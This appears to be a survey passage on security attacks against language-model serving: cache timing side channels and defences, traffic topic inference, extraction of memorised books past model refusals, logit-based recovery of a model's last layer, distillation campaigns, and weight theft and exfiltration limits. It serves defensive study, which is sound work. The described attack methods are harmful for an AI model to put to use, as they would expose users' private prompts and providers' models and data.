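Caches in serving software match tokens or blocks of tokens, not single digits. SGLang can match token by token, so if each token holds three digits, the six-digit number takes about 1,000 guesses, 500 for each half. vLLM by default matches blocks of 16 tokens, and one wrong token makes the whole block miss. If the number lies inside a single block, the attacker again needs 500,000 guesses and must also know the rest of the block.

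*Shadow in the Cache* (Luo, Shao and colleagues, 2025) argues that blocks make timing attacks infeasible, since a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁸⁰ different blocks. That is true if the attacker knows nothing about the block. But if only a first name is missing from a known template, the attacker may be able to find it by trying a list of common names.

The server also caches the attacker's guess, so the same guess will get a fast response the second time whether or not it was right. To repeat a measurement, the attacker has to force the old entry out of the cache, for example by flooding the server with unrelated requests.

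### When attackers can measure the difference

Pennas and colleagues timed cache hits and misses on models with 0.5 to 70 billion weights. The time difference between hits and misses grew with the length of the shared text and the size of the model, because a miss then requires more computation. It was negligible on the smallest model. The difference was smaller on H100 processors than on older A100s because H100s processed misses faster. Heavy traffic hid it almost completely, since requests spent most of their time in a queue whether or not their text was cached. The easiest target is therefore a large model on a server with little traffic, and attackers can choose a time when traffic is low.

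In *Mirage*, Yan and Zhang (2026) ran three published attacks on an undefended SGLang server. EarlyBird searches for one secret token among 467 candidates, and InputSnatch searches for a patient's name and medical condition among 250,000 combinations. OptiLeak sends up to 50 guesses together and checks the order of the replies, because SGLang can be set to serve the request with the longest cached prefix first.

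| Model | EarlyBird | InputSnatch | OptiLeak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5, 1.8 billion weights | 6.2% | 0.0% | 67.6% |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 33.4% | 34.2% | 81.8% |
| Distilled DeepSeek-R1, 14 billion | 92.4% | 59.4% | 68.8% |

The two attacks that measure delays worked better on larger models, as expected from Pennas and colleagues' results. OptiLeak worked well even on the small model. The test conditions favoured the attacker because the server handled one request at a time and matched single tokens.

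All these results come from researchers' own servers, and the evidence from live services is narrower. Yan and Zhang cite a 2025 audit by Gu and colleagues, which showed that outsiders can detect cache reuse in commercial services by timing responses. The audit did not reconstruct other users' prompts.

Large providers also limit who shares a cache. According to Pennas and colleagues, OpenAI shares caches within an organisation, Anthropic within a workspace, Microsoft's Azure within a subscription, Amazon Bedrock within an account and Google's Vertex AI within a project. These limits stop an attacker at another company but not a colleague. They may also fail to protect an app's customers from one another if the app's developer sends everyone's requests through one account.

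### Separate caches and selective sharing

The surest defence is never to reuse one user's cache for another. An operator can give each user a separate cache or add a salt, a value that changes how the server looks up cached text. vLLM can include a salt in the hash it uses to find each cached block, so that identical prompts match only if their salts match too. vLLM added this option after researchers reported the leak as CVE-2025-46570, but it is off by default.

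When each user has a separate cache, one user's requests no longer speed up another's. *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference* (Chu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) found that separate caches increased the time to the first token by 2.3% to 8.9% on a 13-billion-parameter model and by 8.3% to 38.9% on a 70-billion-parameter one. The slowdown depends on how much text users have in common. Reuse between users ranged from 9% to 63% across the paper's three datasets.

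As an alternative to separate caches, SafeKV shares only text that passes a privacy check. Every new cache entry starts as private. Simple rules detect patterns such as email addresses, a model with 1 billion weights checks what the rules let through, and the main model classifies the uncertain cases. The checks run in the background, so users don't wait for them. SafeKV removed up to 40.58% of the delay that separate caches add and stopped over 94% of attacks on average.

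SafeKV struggles to detect text that is private only in context. On prompts with more context, the small model's accuracy fell from about 97% to roughly 50%. Fewer than 8% of requests reach the main model, so when the small model confidently mistakes a secret for public text, the secret becomes available to everyone. SafeKV can make an entry private again if its use looks suspicious, but Chu and colleagues give the warning sign as a high ratio of distinct users to cache hits in one passage and a low ratio in another. Attackers with many accounts raise the ratio and attackers with one account lower it, so a single threshold would miss some of them.

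CacheSolidarity, built by Pennas and colleagues, records who created each cache entry rather than analysing the text. When a second user matches an entry, the system flags it, and other users can no longer reuse text beyond that point that somebody else cached. If many people use the same email template with a different name at the end, they can all reuse the template, but once the system has flagged it, an attacker's guesses at the name always miss the cache.

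CacheSolidarity achieved up to 70% more cache reuse and 30% lower latency than separate caches, but offered no advantage when users had no text in common. It doesn't protect secrets in the first cache entry or stop an attacker who guesses correctly before anyone else has reused the template. In four collections of real prompts, these gaps left about 4% of prompts exposed, compared with about 3% for the team's own version of SafeKV. The risk to one person is small, but an attacker who tries one likely guess on each of thousands of prompts would get some right.

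Administrators can let CacheSolidarity switch off its protection when cache hits and misses take about the same time. The OptiLeak results suggest this is risky. On the 1.8-billion-parameter model, an attacker could learn very little from delays but could still recover two-thirds of the secret tokens from the order of the replies.

### Delaying the answers

Mirage keeps the shared cache and hides the speed difference instead. Yan and Zhang put a gateway between the model and its users, which works as follows:

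1. For each user, it counts the different continuations tried after a sensitive prefix. Repeating the same text doesn't count.
2. It lets the first continuation through at normal speed. A second one soon afterwards triggers delays.
3. It then holds back the first token until about 97% of genuine cache misses would have finished, plus a safety margin. It shifts the later tokens by the same amount, so that they don't arrive in a burst.
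4. If several delayed replies are ready together, it releases them in random order, which defeats OptiLeak.

The graphics processor does no extra work because it still uses the cached text. On Llama 3, producing a token took 150 milliseconds on a first visit to a sensitive prompt, almost the same as without a defence, and 418 milliseconds during an attack.

The table compares the four approaches. The attack results come from Yan and Zhang's tests, except for CacheSolidarity, which they did not test.

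| Defence | What users can share | Attacks that still succeed | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate caches or salts | Nothing | 0–1.0% | Repeated computation for every user |
| SafeKV | Text that passes a privacy check | 0–2.0% | Detection models, and no sharing of sensitive text |
| CacheSolidarity | Text up to the point where users' prompts diverge | About 4% of prompts exposed | Somewhat less reuse than full sharing |
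| Mirage | Everything | 0–0.4% | Delays for suspected attackers and some honest users |

Separate caches are the sensible choice for medical or legal services, since eliminating reuse between users is well worth the extra computation. Pennas and colleagues also recommend full isolation where security must be absolute.

### What Mirage's proof leaves out

Yan and Zhang prove a lower bound on the number of guesses an attacker needs. For near-certain recovery of a secret, it is approximately

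k ≥ N + (H − N) / δ

Here k is the number of guesses, N is how many of them are not delayed, H is the uncertainty about the secret in bits, and δ is the most bits that one delayed reply can leak. A random six-digit number has about 19.9 bits of uncertainty. Yan and Zhang estimate δ at 0.06, so with one undelayed guess the attacker needs at least 1 + 18.9 / 0.06, or about 320 guesses.

A real attack would probably need many more than the proven minimum of 320 requests, but the proof does not guarantee it. Earlier attacks used between 113 and 306 requests per token, according to Chu and colleagues, so that minimum would not deter a determined attacker. The near-zero success rates in the experiments are better evidence that Mirage works than the bound is.

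The bound also depends on δ, which is derived from how well a classifier distinguished delayed hits from misses. Its AUROC was 0.53, where 0.5 is chance. On another model, a classifier that also used the gaps between tokens reached 0.58, which the same conversion turns into a δ of 0.16 and a minimum of about 120 guesses. A better classifier could lower that minimum further.

The free guess is a larger problem because Mirage keeps a separate count for each logged-in user and pools only anonymous ones, even though its threat model allows attackers to create several accounts. If the server matched single digits, an attacker would need about 33 accounts on average to find the six-digit number without triggering a delay. One count for all users would prevent this, but in a stress test it delayed 93% of honest requests, increasing their time to first token from 25 to 87 milliseconds.

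Even one undelayed guess can do harm by confirming a suspicion, such as that a patient's prompt mentions a particular disease. An operator can delay the first guess too, but then every honest user's first visit takes about 417 milliseconds.

Attackers can wait for their count to fade before each guess. In an idealised test, this strategy found the secret 76.5% of the time, compared with about 0.5% by chance. The test reset the count before each guess, kept the victim's text in the cache, and prevented the attacker's own guesses from contaminating the results. Yan and Zhang reply that other traffic would normally push the victim's text out of the cache during the wait. This is plausible for a busy public service, but less so for a company's own server at night.

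Mirage also doesn't cover prefixes the operator has marked public, leaks through the number of tokens in an answer, or attackers who can read the cache directly.

### Reading and altering stored caches

Operators often store KV caches unencrypted because encrypting many gigabytes would slow every answer. Even services that run the model in confidential-computing hardware may keep the cache outside it. Luo and colleagues consider an attacker, such as a dishonest cloud operator, who has both the cache and the model's weights. An intruder who exploited LMCache's pickle flaw could also get the cache, and the weights of many models are public.

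One attack on the key-value cache recovers text by reversing the model's calculations. Each stored value v is the product of a token's internal representation x and a known weight matrix W, so the attacker can sometimes calculate x = v × W⁻¹. In the first layer, x directly identifies the token. The attack recovered almost all the text from an older Llama model but failed on most of the newer models, which store compressed keys and values from which x usually can't be uniquely calculated.

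Another attack works on newer models too. The attacker runs a copy of the model, tries likely next tokens, and compares each resulting cache entry with the stolen one. The right token matches much more closely. Because the attacker tests one token at a time, 16-token blocks offer no protection. With thresholds calibrated on known prompts, the attack recovered nearly all the text from any single layer of five models.

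The attacker doesn't always need the exact weights. When the target was a fine-tuned model, an attack using the weights of its public base model reached a similarity score of 0.89 out of 1 in the first layer, but only 0.26 in the middle layer. Weights from a separately trained model were useless.

In the simplest attack, the attacker appends to the stolen cache an instruction to repeat the previous content, then lets the model continue. This recovers the gist more often than the exact words.

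To prevent all three attacks, Luo and colleagues designed KV-Cloak, which stores each block of keys in scrambled form:

K′ = S × P × K × M

K is the original block, and S and M are secret matrices whose effect the server can reverse. P shuffles the block's tokens differently each time. Shuffling doesn't change the model's answer, because each key already contains its position and attention sums over the tokens, which gives the same result in any order. Without P, an attacker who could submit chosen prompts could compare the resulting scrambled caches and work out S and M.

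A 16-token block has about 2 × 10¹³ possible orders, equivalent to a 44-bit key. Encryption keys are commonly at least 128 bits, so KV-Cloak also depends on keeping S and M secret. Luo and colleagues report that KV-Cloak reduced the recovered text to noise and added less than 1% to response times in most cases. It does not protect against timing attacks, because cached text still produces faster answers.

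An attacker who can also write to the cache can change what the model says. In *Whose Narrative is it Anyway?*, Ganesh, Iyer and Ananthan (2025) interrupted answers about espresso and replaced part of the cache with cached data from a text about the life cycle of stars, leaving the user's prompt unchanged. The topic changed in 64 of 324 runs, all of which overwrote every layer. The list of settings implies that about 108 runs overwrote every layer, so roughly 59% of those changed the topic.

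The results were hard to control. In one set of runs, replacing a quarter of the cached tokens changed the topic only after about 800 more tokens. Replacing half made the model repeat itself until it reached its length limit, and replacing three-quarters changed the topic at once, though the answer still ended with a table about coffee. Ganesh and colleagues tried only one pair of topics, so it isn't clear whether an attacker could insert something more useful, such as an instruction to an agent. Operators could detect tampering with a keyed checksum on each stored block, which an intruder can't recalculate without the key.

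### Caches for documents and similar questions

Prefix caching is less useful for chatbots that look up documents, because each user's private instructions or conversation history may come before the document. LMCache can reuse a document's cache wherever the document appears in the prompt. *Agent-Assisted Side-Channel Attacks on Non-Prefix KV Cache in RAG* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that ordinary prefix guessing failed in this setting in laboratory tests. The attacker could guess the right document but not the private text before it, and the timing difference shrank from 17.68 milliseconds to 0.06.

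LMCache reuses text in chunks of a fixed size and recomputes any tokens left over where the pieces join. Each chunk adds a fixed delay and each leftover token adds a further one, so an attacker can calculate the length of the private text from the total delay. The attacker then guesses the tokens at the join one at a time, using candidates suggested by a language model. When there were few possible answers, this attack recovered up to 100% of the targets, with as few as 63 requests per token. Sun and colleagues propose padding the text to whole chunks and making every join take the same time, and report that this removes the timing signal with little overhead.

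Some services also return a stored answer when a new question is similar enough to an old one. A hit then skips generating the whole answer, not just prefill, so the difference in response time is much easier to measure. In Yan and Zhang's laboratory tests, the difference was 70 to 450 milliseconds, and an attacker could identify which of ten medical topics another user had asked about with 96% to 99% accuracy. A version of Mirage that counts the topics each user tries reduced the attacker's accuracy to between 4% and 13%, about the same as guessing.

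### Topics from encrypted traffic

Internet providers, governments and the owners of public Wi-Fi networks can see the encrypted traffic between users and chatbots without having an account on the service. Encryption hides the text but adds only a constant number of bytes to it:

size of encrypted data = size of original data + C

Most chatbots send each token as soon as it is ready, so packet sizes reveal the lengths of the tokens, and the gaps between packets show how quickly the model produced them. In 2024, Weiss and colleagues used token lengths to reconstruct plausible versions of chatbots' answers.

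In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) of Microsoft tested whether an observer could recognise a conversation's topic. They recorded their own traffic with 28 models on live commercial services. They sent 100 wordings of a question about whether money laundering is legal, 100 times each, mixed with 11,716 unrelated questions. They then trained classifiers on packet sizes and timing, and tested them on wordings not in the training data.

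One projection assumes a network where only one conversation in about 10,000 concerns money laundering. For 17 of the 28 models, the classifier could find a fifth of those conversations with no false alerts.

This projection rests on a small test. For four of those models, precision drops to 10.5% when the classifier has to find half of the target conversations. A single false alarm among about 2,340 ordinary questions, a fifth of the total, would produce that figure. At that rate, there would be 4.3 false alarms per 10,000 ordinary conversations for every 0.5 correct detections. The 100% figure therefore shows only that the classifier raised no false alarms in a test of roughly this size. An internet provider monitoring millions of conversations would probably get some false alarms.

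McDonald and Bar Or acknowledge that real traffic may be harder to classify, but expect attackers to do better with more training data or several conversations from the same person. The study covered one narrow topic and single questions, so it doesn't show how well an observer could recognise a broader subject, such as political dissent.

Three defences were tested on GPT-4o mini, which was unusually hard to protect. The scores summarise a classifier's precision across all detection rates, and a perfect classifier would score 100%.

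| Defence | Score before | Score after | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding random text to each packet | 97.5% | 92.9% | Larger packets |
| Sending five tokens at a time | 98.2% | 94.8% | Text appears in bursts |
| Adding fake packets | 98.1% | 93.3% | Two to three times the traffic |

The reductions matter even though they look small, because when a topic is rare, a slight rise in false alarms makes most alerts wrong. McDonald and Bar Or therefore think random padding is probably enough against current attacks. For most other models they tested, sending at least five tokens at a time removed most of the risk.

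Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, had added random padding after Weiss and colleagues' attack. McDonald and Bar Or began notifying providers in June 2025, and OpenAI and Microsoft then added similar padding. Google, Anthropic and Alibaba were already sending tokens in groups, probably for other reasons. The projected precision stayed below 1% for two Google models that sent about 55 tokens at a time, but Alibaba's models, which sent about four, were among the 17 most exposed. Sending packets of equal size at a fixed rate could hide more, but it would use much more bandwidth and slow down the answers.

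## Extracting training data and copying models through queries

A customer can sometimes extract part of a model's training data, recover some of its weights, or copy much of its ability by sending queries and saving the answers. These attacks use ordinary access to the service and need no bug, side channel or stolen weight file.

### Memorised books

A model has memorised a text if its weights encode the text closely enough to reproduce it. Extraction means getting the model to write the text out. Cooper (2026) explains in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* that researchers usually measure memorisation through extraction. They normally require a match of at least 50 tokens, or about 37 words, because a shorter match may be coincidence.

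In the standard extraction test, a researcher gives the model 50 tokens of known training text and checks whether it produces the next 50. Chatbots rarely continue text this way, but in 2023 Nasr and colleagues found that asking ChatGPT to repeat one word forever made it produce training data. The longest exact match was just over 4,000 characters.

Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, recovered far more text from four commercial models in August and September 2025. They gave each model the opening words of a book, told it to continue the text exactly, and kept asking for more. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied at once. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 complied only after the team tried many randomly altered versions of the instruction. The team counted only near-exact passages of at least 100 words. The table gives the results for the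 first Harry Potter novel.

| Model | Altered instructions tried | Share of book recovered | Longest passage | Cost of continuing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 258 | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 0 | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 5,179 | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 |

The settings differed between models, so the table is not a ranking. Most of the other books yielded 10% or less. As a control, the team tried a novel published after the models' training data ended, and no model passed the opening test.

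Famous novels are an easy target because many copies circulate online. A private letter may appear only once in the training data, and an attacker using this method would also have to know how the letter begins.

GPT-4.1 stopped at the end of the first chapter, but it sometimes accepted a request it had refused earlier. A refusal therefore doesn't show that the text is missing from the weights. Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, tested this on Llama 3.1 405B, which is available with and without chat training. The version without chat training readily reproduced books. The chat version hardly did, but fine-tuning it on Haruki Murakami's novels brought back most of the memorised text.

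Liu and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to expand plot summaries into full prose, then gave them summaries of other books. They report that the models reproduced up to 85–90% of a book. Cooper considers this figure invalid because it counts matches of only five words and pools them over 100 attempts per excerpt, and because the summaries may give away some of the wording.

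Liu and colleagues' breakdown by length largely supports Cooper's objection. For test books by authors outside the fine-tuning data, matches covered 48.5% of a book on average, but only 5.6% of the covered words were in matches of more than 50 words, or roughly 2.7% of a book. Cooper also criticises a lack of control experiments, though one version of the paper includes two, in which chance matches were well below the main results. The effect is real for some books. Fine-tuned GPT-4o reproduced 68.9% of *Coraline* in passages of more than 50 words, whereas the ordinary model never matched more than 26 words in a row from any test book.

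### Membership inference

In membership inference, an attacker tries to find out whether a particular text was in the training data, even if the model doesn't reproduce it. If a model was trained only on the records of patients with one disease, confirming that someone's record was included would reveal that person's diagnosis.

Most methods rely on models predicting their training text slightly better than similar new text. The difficulty is that some texts are easy to predict anyway. A strong method called LiRA deals with this by training many reference models, some with the text and some without it, and recording each one's prediction error. The attacker then calculates

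ratio = P(observed error | text included) / P(observed error | text left out)

A high ratio suggests that the target model was trained on the text. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes and Shumailov, 2025) applies LiRA to models with 10 million to 1 billion weights, using reference models trained on more than 20 billion tokens. The attack worked better than chance, but its AUROC stayed below 0.7 in practical settings. Weaker methods that avoid training reference models had proved unreliable.

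Many earlier successes came from badly designed tests. Researchers often used articles from before the model's training cutoff as the texts it had trained on, and newer articles as the texts it hadn't. New articles mention new events and people, so a method could separate the groups by date without detecting anything about the model. In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024), Duan and colleagues drew both groups from the same source, and most attacks then did barely better than guessing. In *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (2024), Das, Zhang and Tramèr found that simple rules that didn't use the model at all outperformed the attacks on published test sets.

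Pretraining also makes it hard to detect whether a text was in the training data, because the model sees most texts only a few times among trillions of tokens. A long extracted passage is much better evidence of membership than a small difference in prediction error.

### Recovering a model's last layer

In 2024 researchers showed that customers could also recover some of a commercial model's weights. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, by Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, exploits the last step in computing an answer:

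z = W × h

Here h is the hidden vector, a list of d numbers the model computes from the text so far. W is a matrix with one row for each token in the vocabulary, and z gives each token's score.

Suppose h had only two numbers, a and b, and the vocabulary had three tokens with the rows (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). The scores would be a, b and a + b. The third score would be the sum of the other two for every prompt, so an attacker who collected enough scores could work out that h has two numbers.

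The same reasoning applies to a real model, where the vocabulary is much larger than d. The attacker puts many score vectors side by side in a matrix Z. The rank of Z is the largest number of its columns that can be chosen so that none is a combination of the others. Z equals W × H, where the columns of H are the hidden vectors, so its rank cannot exceed d. As the attacker adds score vectors, the rank rises to d and stops, which reveals the size of the hidden vector.

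A standard decomposition of Z then gives the attacker W × G, the last layer W multiplied by an unknown invertible matrix G. The attacker can't determine G from more answers, because W × G combined with G⁻¹ × h produces exactly the same scores as W combined with h.

Commercial services returned only the few highest scores, but some also let customers raise the scores of chosen tokens. An attacker could use this option to push each token in turn into the returned list. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues recovered the last layer of two older OpenAI models, Ada and Babbage, for under $20. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, they found the size of the hidden vector and estimated that recovering the whole layer would cost under $2,000.

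OpenAI and Google then changed their interfaces to block the attack or make it more expensive, mainly by stopping customers from using score adjustments to read hidden probabilities. The fix took a useful option away from some developers and protected only the last layer, a small part of the model. In a 70-billion-weight model with a vocabulary of 131,072 tokens and hidden vectors of 8,192 numbers, that layer has about 1.07 billion weights, or 1.5% of the total.

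### Ordinary and illicit distillation

A competitor can copy much of what a model does without learning any of its weights. In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on the answers of another, the teacher. The simplest form is supervised fine-tuning on the teacher's answers. A student can learn more from answers that show each step of the reasoning, so reasoning is especially valuable to copy. The teacher can also grade the student's answers, and the grades can be used as rewards for reinforcement learning.

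Developers routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones, and they may distil someone else's if the licence allows it. Training a competing model on a service's answers breaches the contract if the service's terms forbid it, as does using false details to get around a ban on customers from a particular country. Paying with stolen cards or using stolen login keys is a crime whatever the customer does with the answers.

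Reports often blur these differences. Fortune (2026) wrote that Anthropic had accused three Chinese companies of violating "corporate law", but Anthropic's statement, *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), alleges that they used fraudulent accounts and violated Anthropic's terms of service and regional restrictions.

### The campaigns alleged in 2026

Anthropic made that first accusation in February and accused seven companies in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September. The table gives Anthropic's counts of exchanges with its Claude models.

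| Company | Reported in February | Reported in September |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not accused | 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot AI | 3.4 million | 23 million, May to July |
| MiniMax | 13 million | No count |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million in 14 days |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Not accused | 3.4 million in 17 days |
| Xiaomi | Not accused | 400,000 in 20 days |
| SenseTime | Not accused | No count |

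Anthropic had given a lower figure for Alibaba in a letter to US lawmakers. Lawfare reports that figure as 28.8 million exchanges through more than 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June.

These counts measure use of Claude, not how much any student model improved. They include some exchanges that were not training data, since Alibaba also used Claude to build its development software and Zhipu used it to grade and clean data. Anthropic says its own experiments produced significant gains from fewer exchanges, but it gives no figures and has a commercial interest in the matter.

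OpenAI made similar accusations in a letter dated 12 February to a committee of the US House of Representatives. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* quotes OpenAI as accusing DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American laboratories' work. The article adds that the American companies also face accusations of training on other people's data without permission.

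In September three US agencies backed the US companies. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) calls distillation a legitimate technique but argues that it had become the core of six Chinese companies' development. Some of its details are inconsistent. It lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after R1 came out. This mismatch makes the list weak evidence that DeepSeek distilled any particular model, though it doesn't disprove the wider claim.

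None of the six companies answered requests for comment, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. A Chinese embassy spokesman, Liu Chang, dismissed the allegations as a deliberate attack on China's progress in AI. Alibaba had also not replied to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times in June. Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, quote Tian Feng, a former head of SenseTime's research institute, as saying that the whole industry uses distillation and that Anthropic wants to hold Chinese competitors back. The whole industry does use distillation, but that doesn't rebut the charge of fraudulent accounts.

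The US government's main formal step before the advisory was a modest one, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It directs defence, energy and intelligence officials to form partnerships with willing companies to protect advanced AI, including from "malicious distillation attacks". The partnerships may share intelligence about threats and test defences. The memorandum does not define or prohibit distillation.

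### Requests that look harmless

Anthropic's February statement gives an example of a typical distillation prompt, in which the user asks the model to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning in full. Thousands of honest customers might write something similar, so a filter that checks one prompt at a time can't detect a distillation campaign. A campaign is recognizable because hundreds of coordinated accounts send tens of thousands of variations on that prompt, all aimed at the same ability.

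The prompts may even come from people who have no part in the copying. Anthropic alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their own customers' requests to Claude, showed the customers Claude's answers, and saved exchanges for training. In one ten-day period, Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests through a network of 5,380 accounts, an average of fewer than six per account per day. The practice also exposed the customers' private data, including passwords, to another company.

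Other developers buy recorded conversations from resellers, as Anthropic says SenseTime did. The buyer never contacts the provider, so the provider has no suspicious accounts to find. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, considers this route harder to stop than direct attacks.

Extracting training data is somewhat easier to notice, since a long series of requests to continue a novel is unusual. But the requests contain nothing dangerous, and a filter on the answers has to recognise the text as someone else's. That is feasible for published books but much harder for private letters.

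### Protecting the training data

Deduplication reduces memorisation because models memorise repeated text more readily. It takes computing time, can miss copies with small differences, and has to cover whole collections. Liu and colleagues found that about 90% of the extracted passages longer than 150 words were absent from two large sets of web pages. But nearly all the books they came from were in known pirate libraries, so the models had probably trained on complete copies.

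Differential privacy offers a mathematical guarantee. Let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in one record, M the training procedure, and S any set of models that training might produce. The procedure is differentially private if always

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ

The number ε limits how much one record can change the probability of any result, and δ is a tiny allowance for exceptions. Suppose an attacker thinks there is an even chance that a record was included. If δ is negligible, nothing about the finished model can make the attacker more than 52.5% sure when ε is 0.1, or 73% sure when it is 1. When ε is 8, the limit is 99.97%, so the guarantee is very weak, although real attacks usually fall well short of the limit.

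To achieve this, developers clip each record's gradient, much as some federated servers clip updates, and add random noise:

w_new = w − η × (clip(g₁) + … + clip(gₙ) + noise) / n

The noise hides what remains of each record's influence, but it also hides useful information, so training needs more computation and produces a weaker model. Google's VaultGemma, a 1-billion-weight model released in 2025, has an ε of at most 2 for each passage of 1,024 tokens. Google likened its abilities to those of ordinary models from about five years earlier.

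The guarantee also weakens when a secret is repeated. If ten passages contain the same secret, the limit is ten times ε, so developers who use differential privacy still need to remove duplicates. Neither measure prevents distillation, because the attacker wants the model's general ability rather than specific training data.

Hiding the model's scores made it harder to recover the last layer, but it does less to prevent membership inference. *Towards Label-Only Membership Inference Attack against Pre-trained Large Language Models* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that uses only the text of answers and matched advanced score-based attacks on five open models. Hiding the scores brings a fairly small gain in privacy, and it stops developers from using them to judge how confident a model is.

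### Limits, detection and watermarks

Limits on requests per account do little against attackers with thousands of accounts. Alibaba's alleged 151 million exchanges over three months come to about 1.6 million a day. Anthropic once found a reseller running more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at the same time. With 20,000 accounts, that volume would take about 82 requests from each account per day. A cap low enough to prevent this would also stop many programmers from using a coding agent.

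Providers therefore look for links between accounts, such as shared payment methods or synchronised requests. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists other warning signs from the US advisory, including round-the-clock use and new subscriptions that immediately reach their limit. An honest company running automated jobs may show the same signs. Identity checks can resolve some of these cases, but they inconvenience customers and require the provider to hold more personal data.

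Banning accounts often just moves the traffic. When Anthropic closed a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly switched to a second pool. Zhipu stopped trying to copy Claude Fable's hacking skills because of the model's stronger safeguards, but turned to an older Claude model and another American company's model.

The US agencies also recommend giving suspected attackers slightly altered answers without telling them. This makes the copied data less useful without prompting the attackers to open new accounts. The Next Web objects that every false alarm would leave an honest customer with worse answers and no way to know. An open refusal would be safer for a customer using the answers in medicine or engineering.

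Anthropic makes Claude harder to copy by showing all users a summary of its reasoning instead of the full version, so honest customers can't check the full version either. Several companies found ways to recover the full reasoning, including by tricking Claude into restoring it in a new session. Anthropic has since restricted how new accounts can edit earlier parts of a conversation, which also limits legitimate software that relies on such edits.

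A watermark can help prove copying afterwards. At each step, the provider uses a secret key to mark about half the vocabulary as favoured and makes the model choose favoured tokens slightly more often. An ordinary 1,000-token text would contain about 500 favoured tokens, and fewer than one in 10,000 such texts would contain 560 or more. A student model trained on enough watermarked answers picks up the same preference. In *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024), Sander and colleagues detected this preference in an open student model even when only 5% of its training text was watermarked.

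Watermarking can slightly reduce the quality of answers, and paraphrasing them before training weakens the signal. A positive test also doesn't show how the student model's developer got the answers. Customers post AI-written text on the web, so a developer might have collected watermarked text without opening an account.

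## Theft and alteration of weights on the machines that run them

Copying a model through queries produces an imitation. Someone who steals the weight file gets the exact model.

Operators can encrypt weights in storage and while moving them between machines. But a graphics processor has to multiply and add the actual numbers, so it needs the weights in readable form while the model runs. Methods for computing on encrypted numbers are far too slow for large models.

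People who may be able to reach the readable copy include employees with legitimate access, intruders who exploit bugs in the serving software, staff at the cloud company that rents out the machines, and technicians who can attach a device to the hardware. *Securing AI Model Weights*, by the US research organisation RAND (2024), lists 38 ways to steal weights, from exploiting known software bugs to bribery and armed break-ins. The experts RAND interviewed generally agreed that insiders are a significant risk, but disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some wanted no more than a few dozen, while others thought such a strict limit unnecessary or impractical.

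### RAND's five security levels

RAND defines five security levels by the attackers that each should stop. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of added measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Multifactor login, regular software updates |
| SL2 | Professionals making untargeted or moderate-effort attacks | Weights kept on servers and off laptops, outside security reviews |
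| SL3 | Cybercrime groups and insiders | Software that lets staff use the weights but makes copying hard |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Hardware limits on outgoing data, confidential computing |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on a fully isolated network, except when serving customers |

In 2024 RAND considered SL5 impossible and expected companies to need government help to reach it. Its experts largely agreed on the measures for SL1 and SL2 but not on those for the top levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, and others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. The levels are therefore more useful for comparing companies' precautions than for predicting whether an attack will succeed.

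Several groups have since worked towards SL5. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes a project with more than 50 participants, including decision-makers from AI laboratories. According to MATS, a research training programme, the project's team has written a first SL5 standard and is building mock data centres in coordination with leading laboratories, with a target date of 2028. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extends the levels to technical know-how, which is harder to protect because an employee can give some of it away in a short conversation.

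The leading laboratories have not publicly stated which of RAND's security levels they have reached, according to *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI. The speaker also says researchers sometimes still keep weights on their laptops, which would fall short of the measures for SL2. Without such statements from the laboratories, outsiders can't tell whether a company's security matches the value of its models.

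### Limits on outgoing data

Large models are slow to steal over a restricted connection. The time needed is

time = size of the weights / rate at which data can leave

An attacker sending out one terabyte of weights at 10 megabytes a second would need about 28 hours. At 100 kilobytes a second, it would take about 116 days, which gives the owner much more time to notice. But these estimates depend on assumptions that an attacker can break.

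| Situation | Time to steal a one-terabyte model |
|---|---|
| Limit of 10 megabytes a second | 28 hours |
| Limit of 100 kilobytes a second | 116 days |
| The same limit, with the weights compressed to a quarter of their size | 29 days |
| The same limit on each of 10,000 servers, all leaking different parts | 17 minutes |
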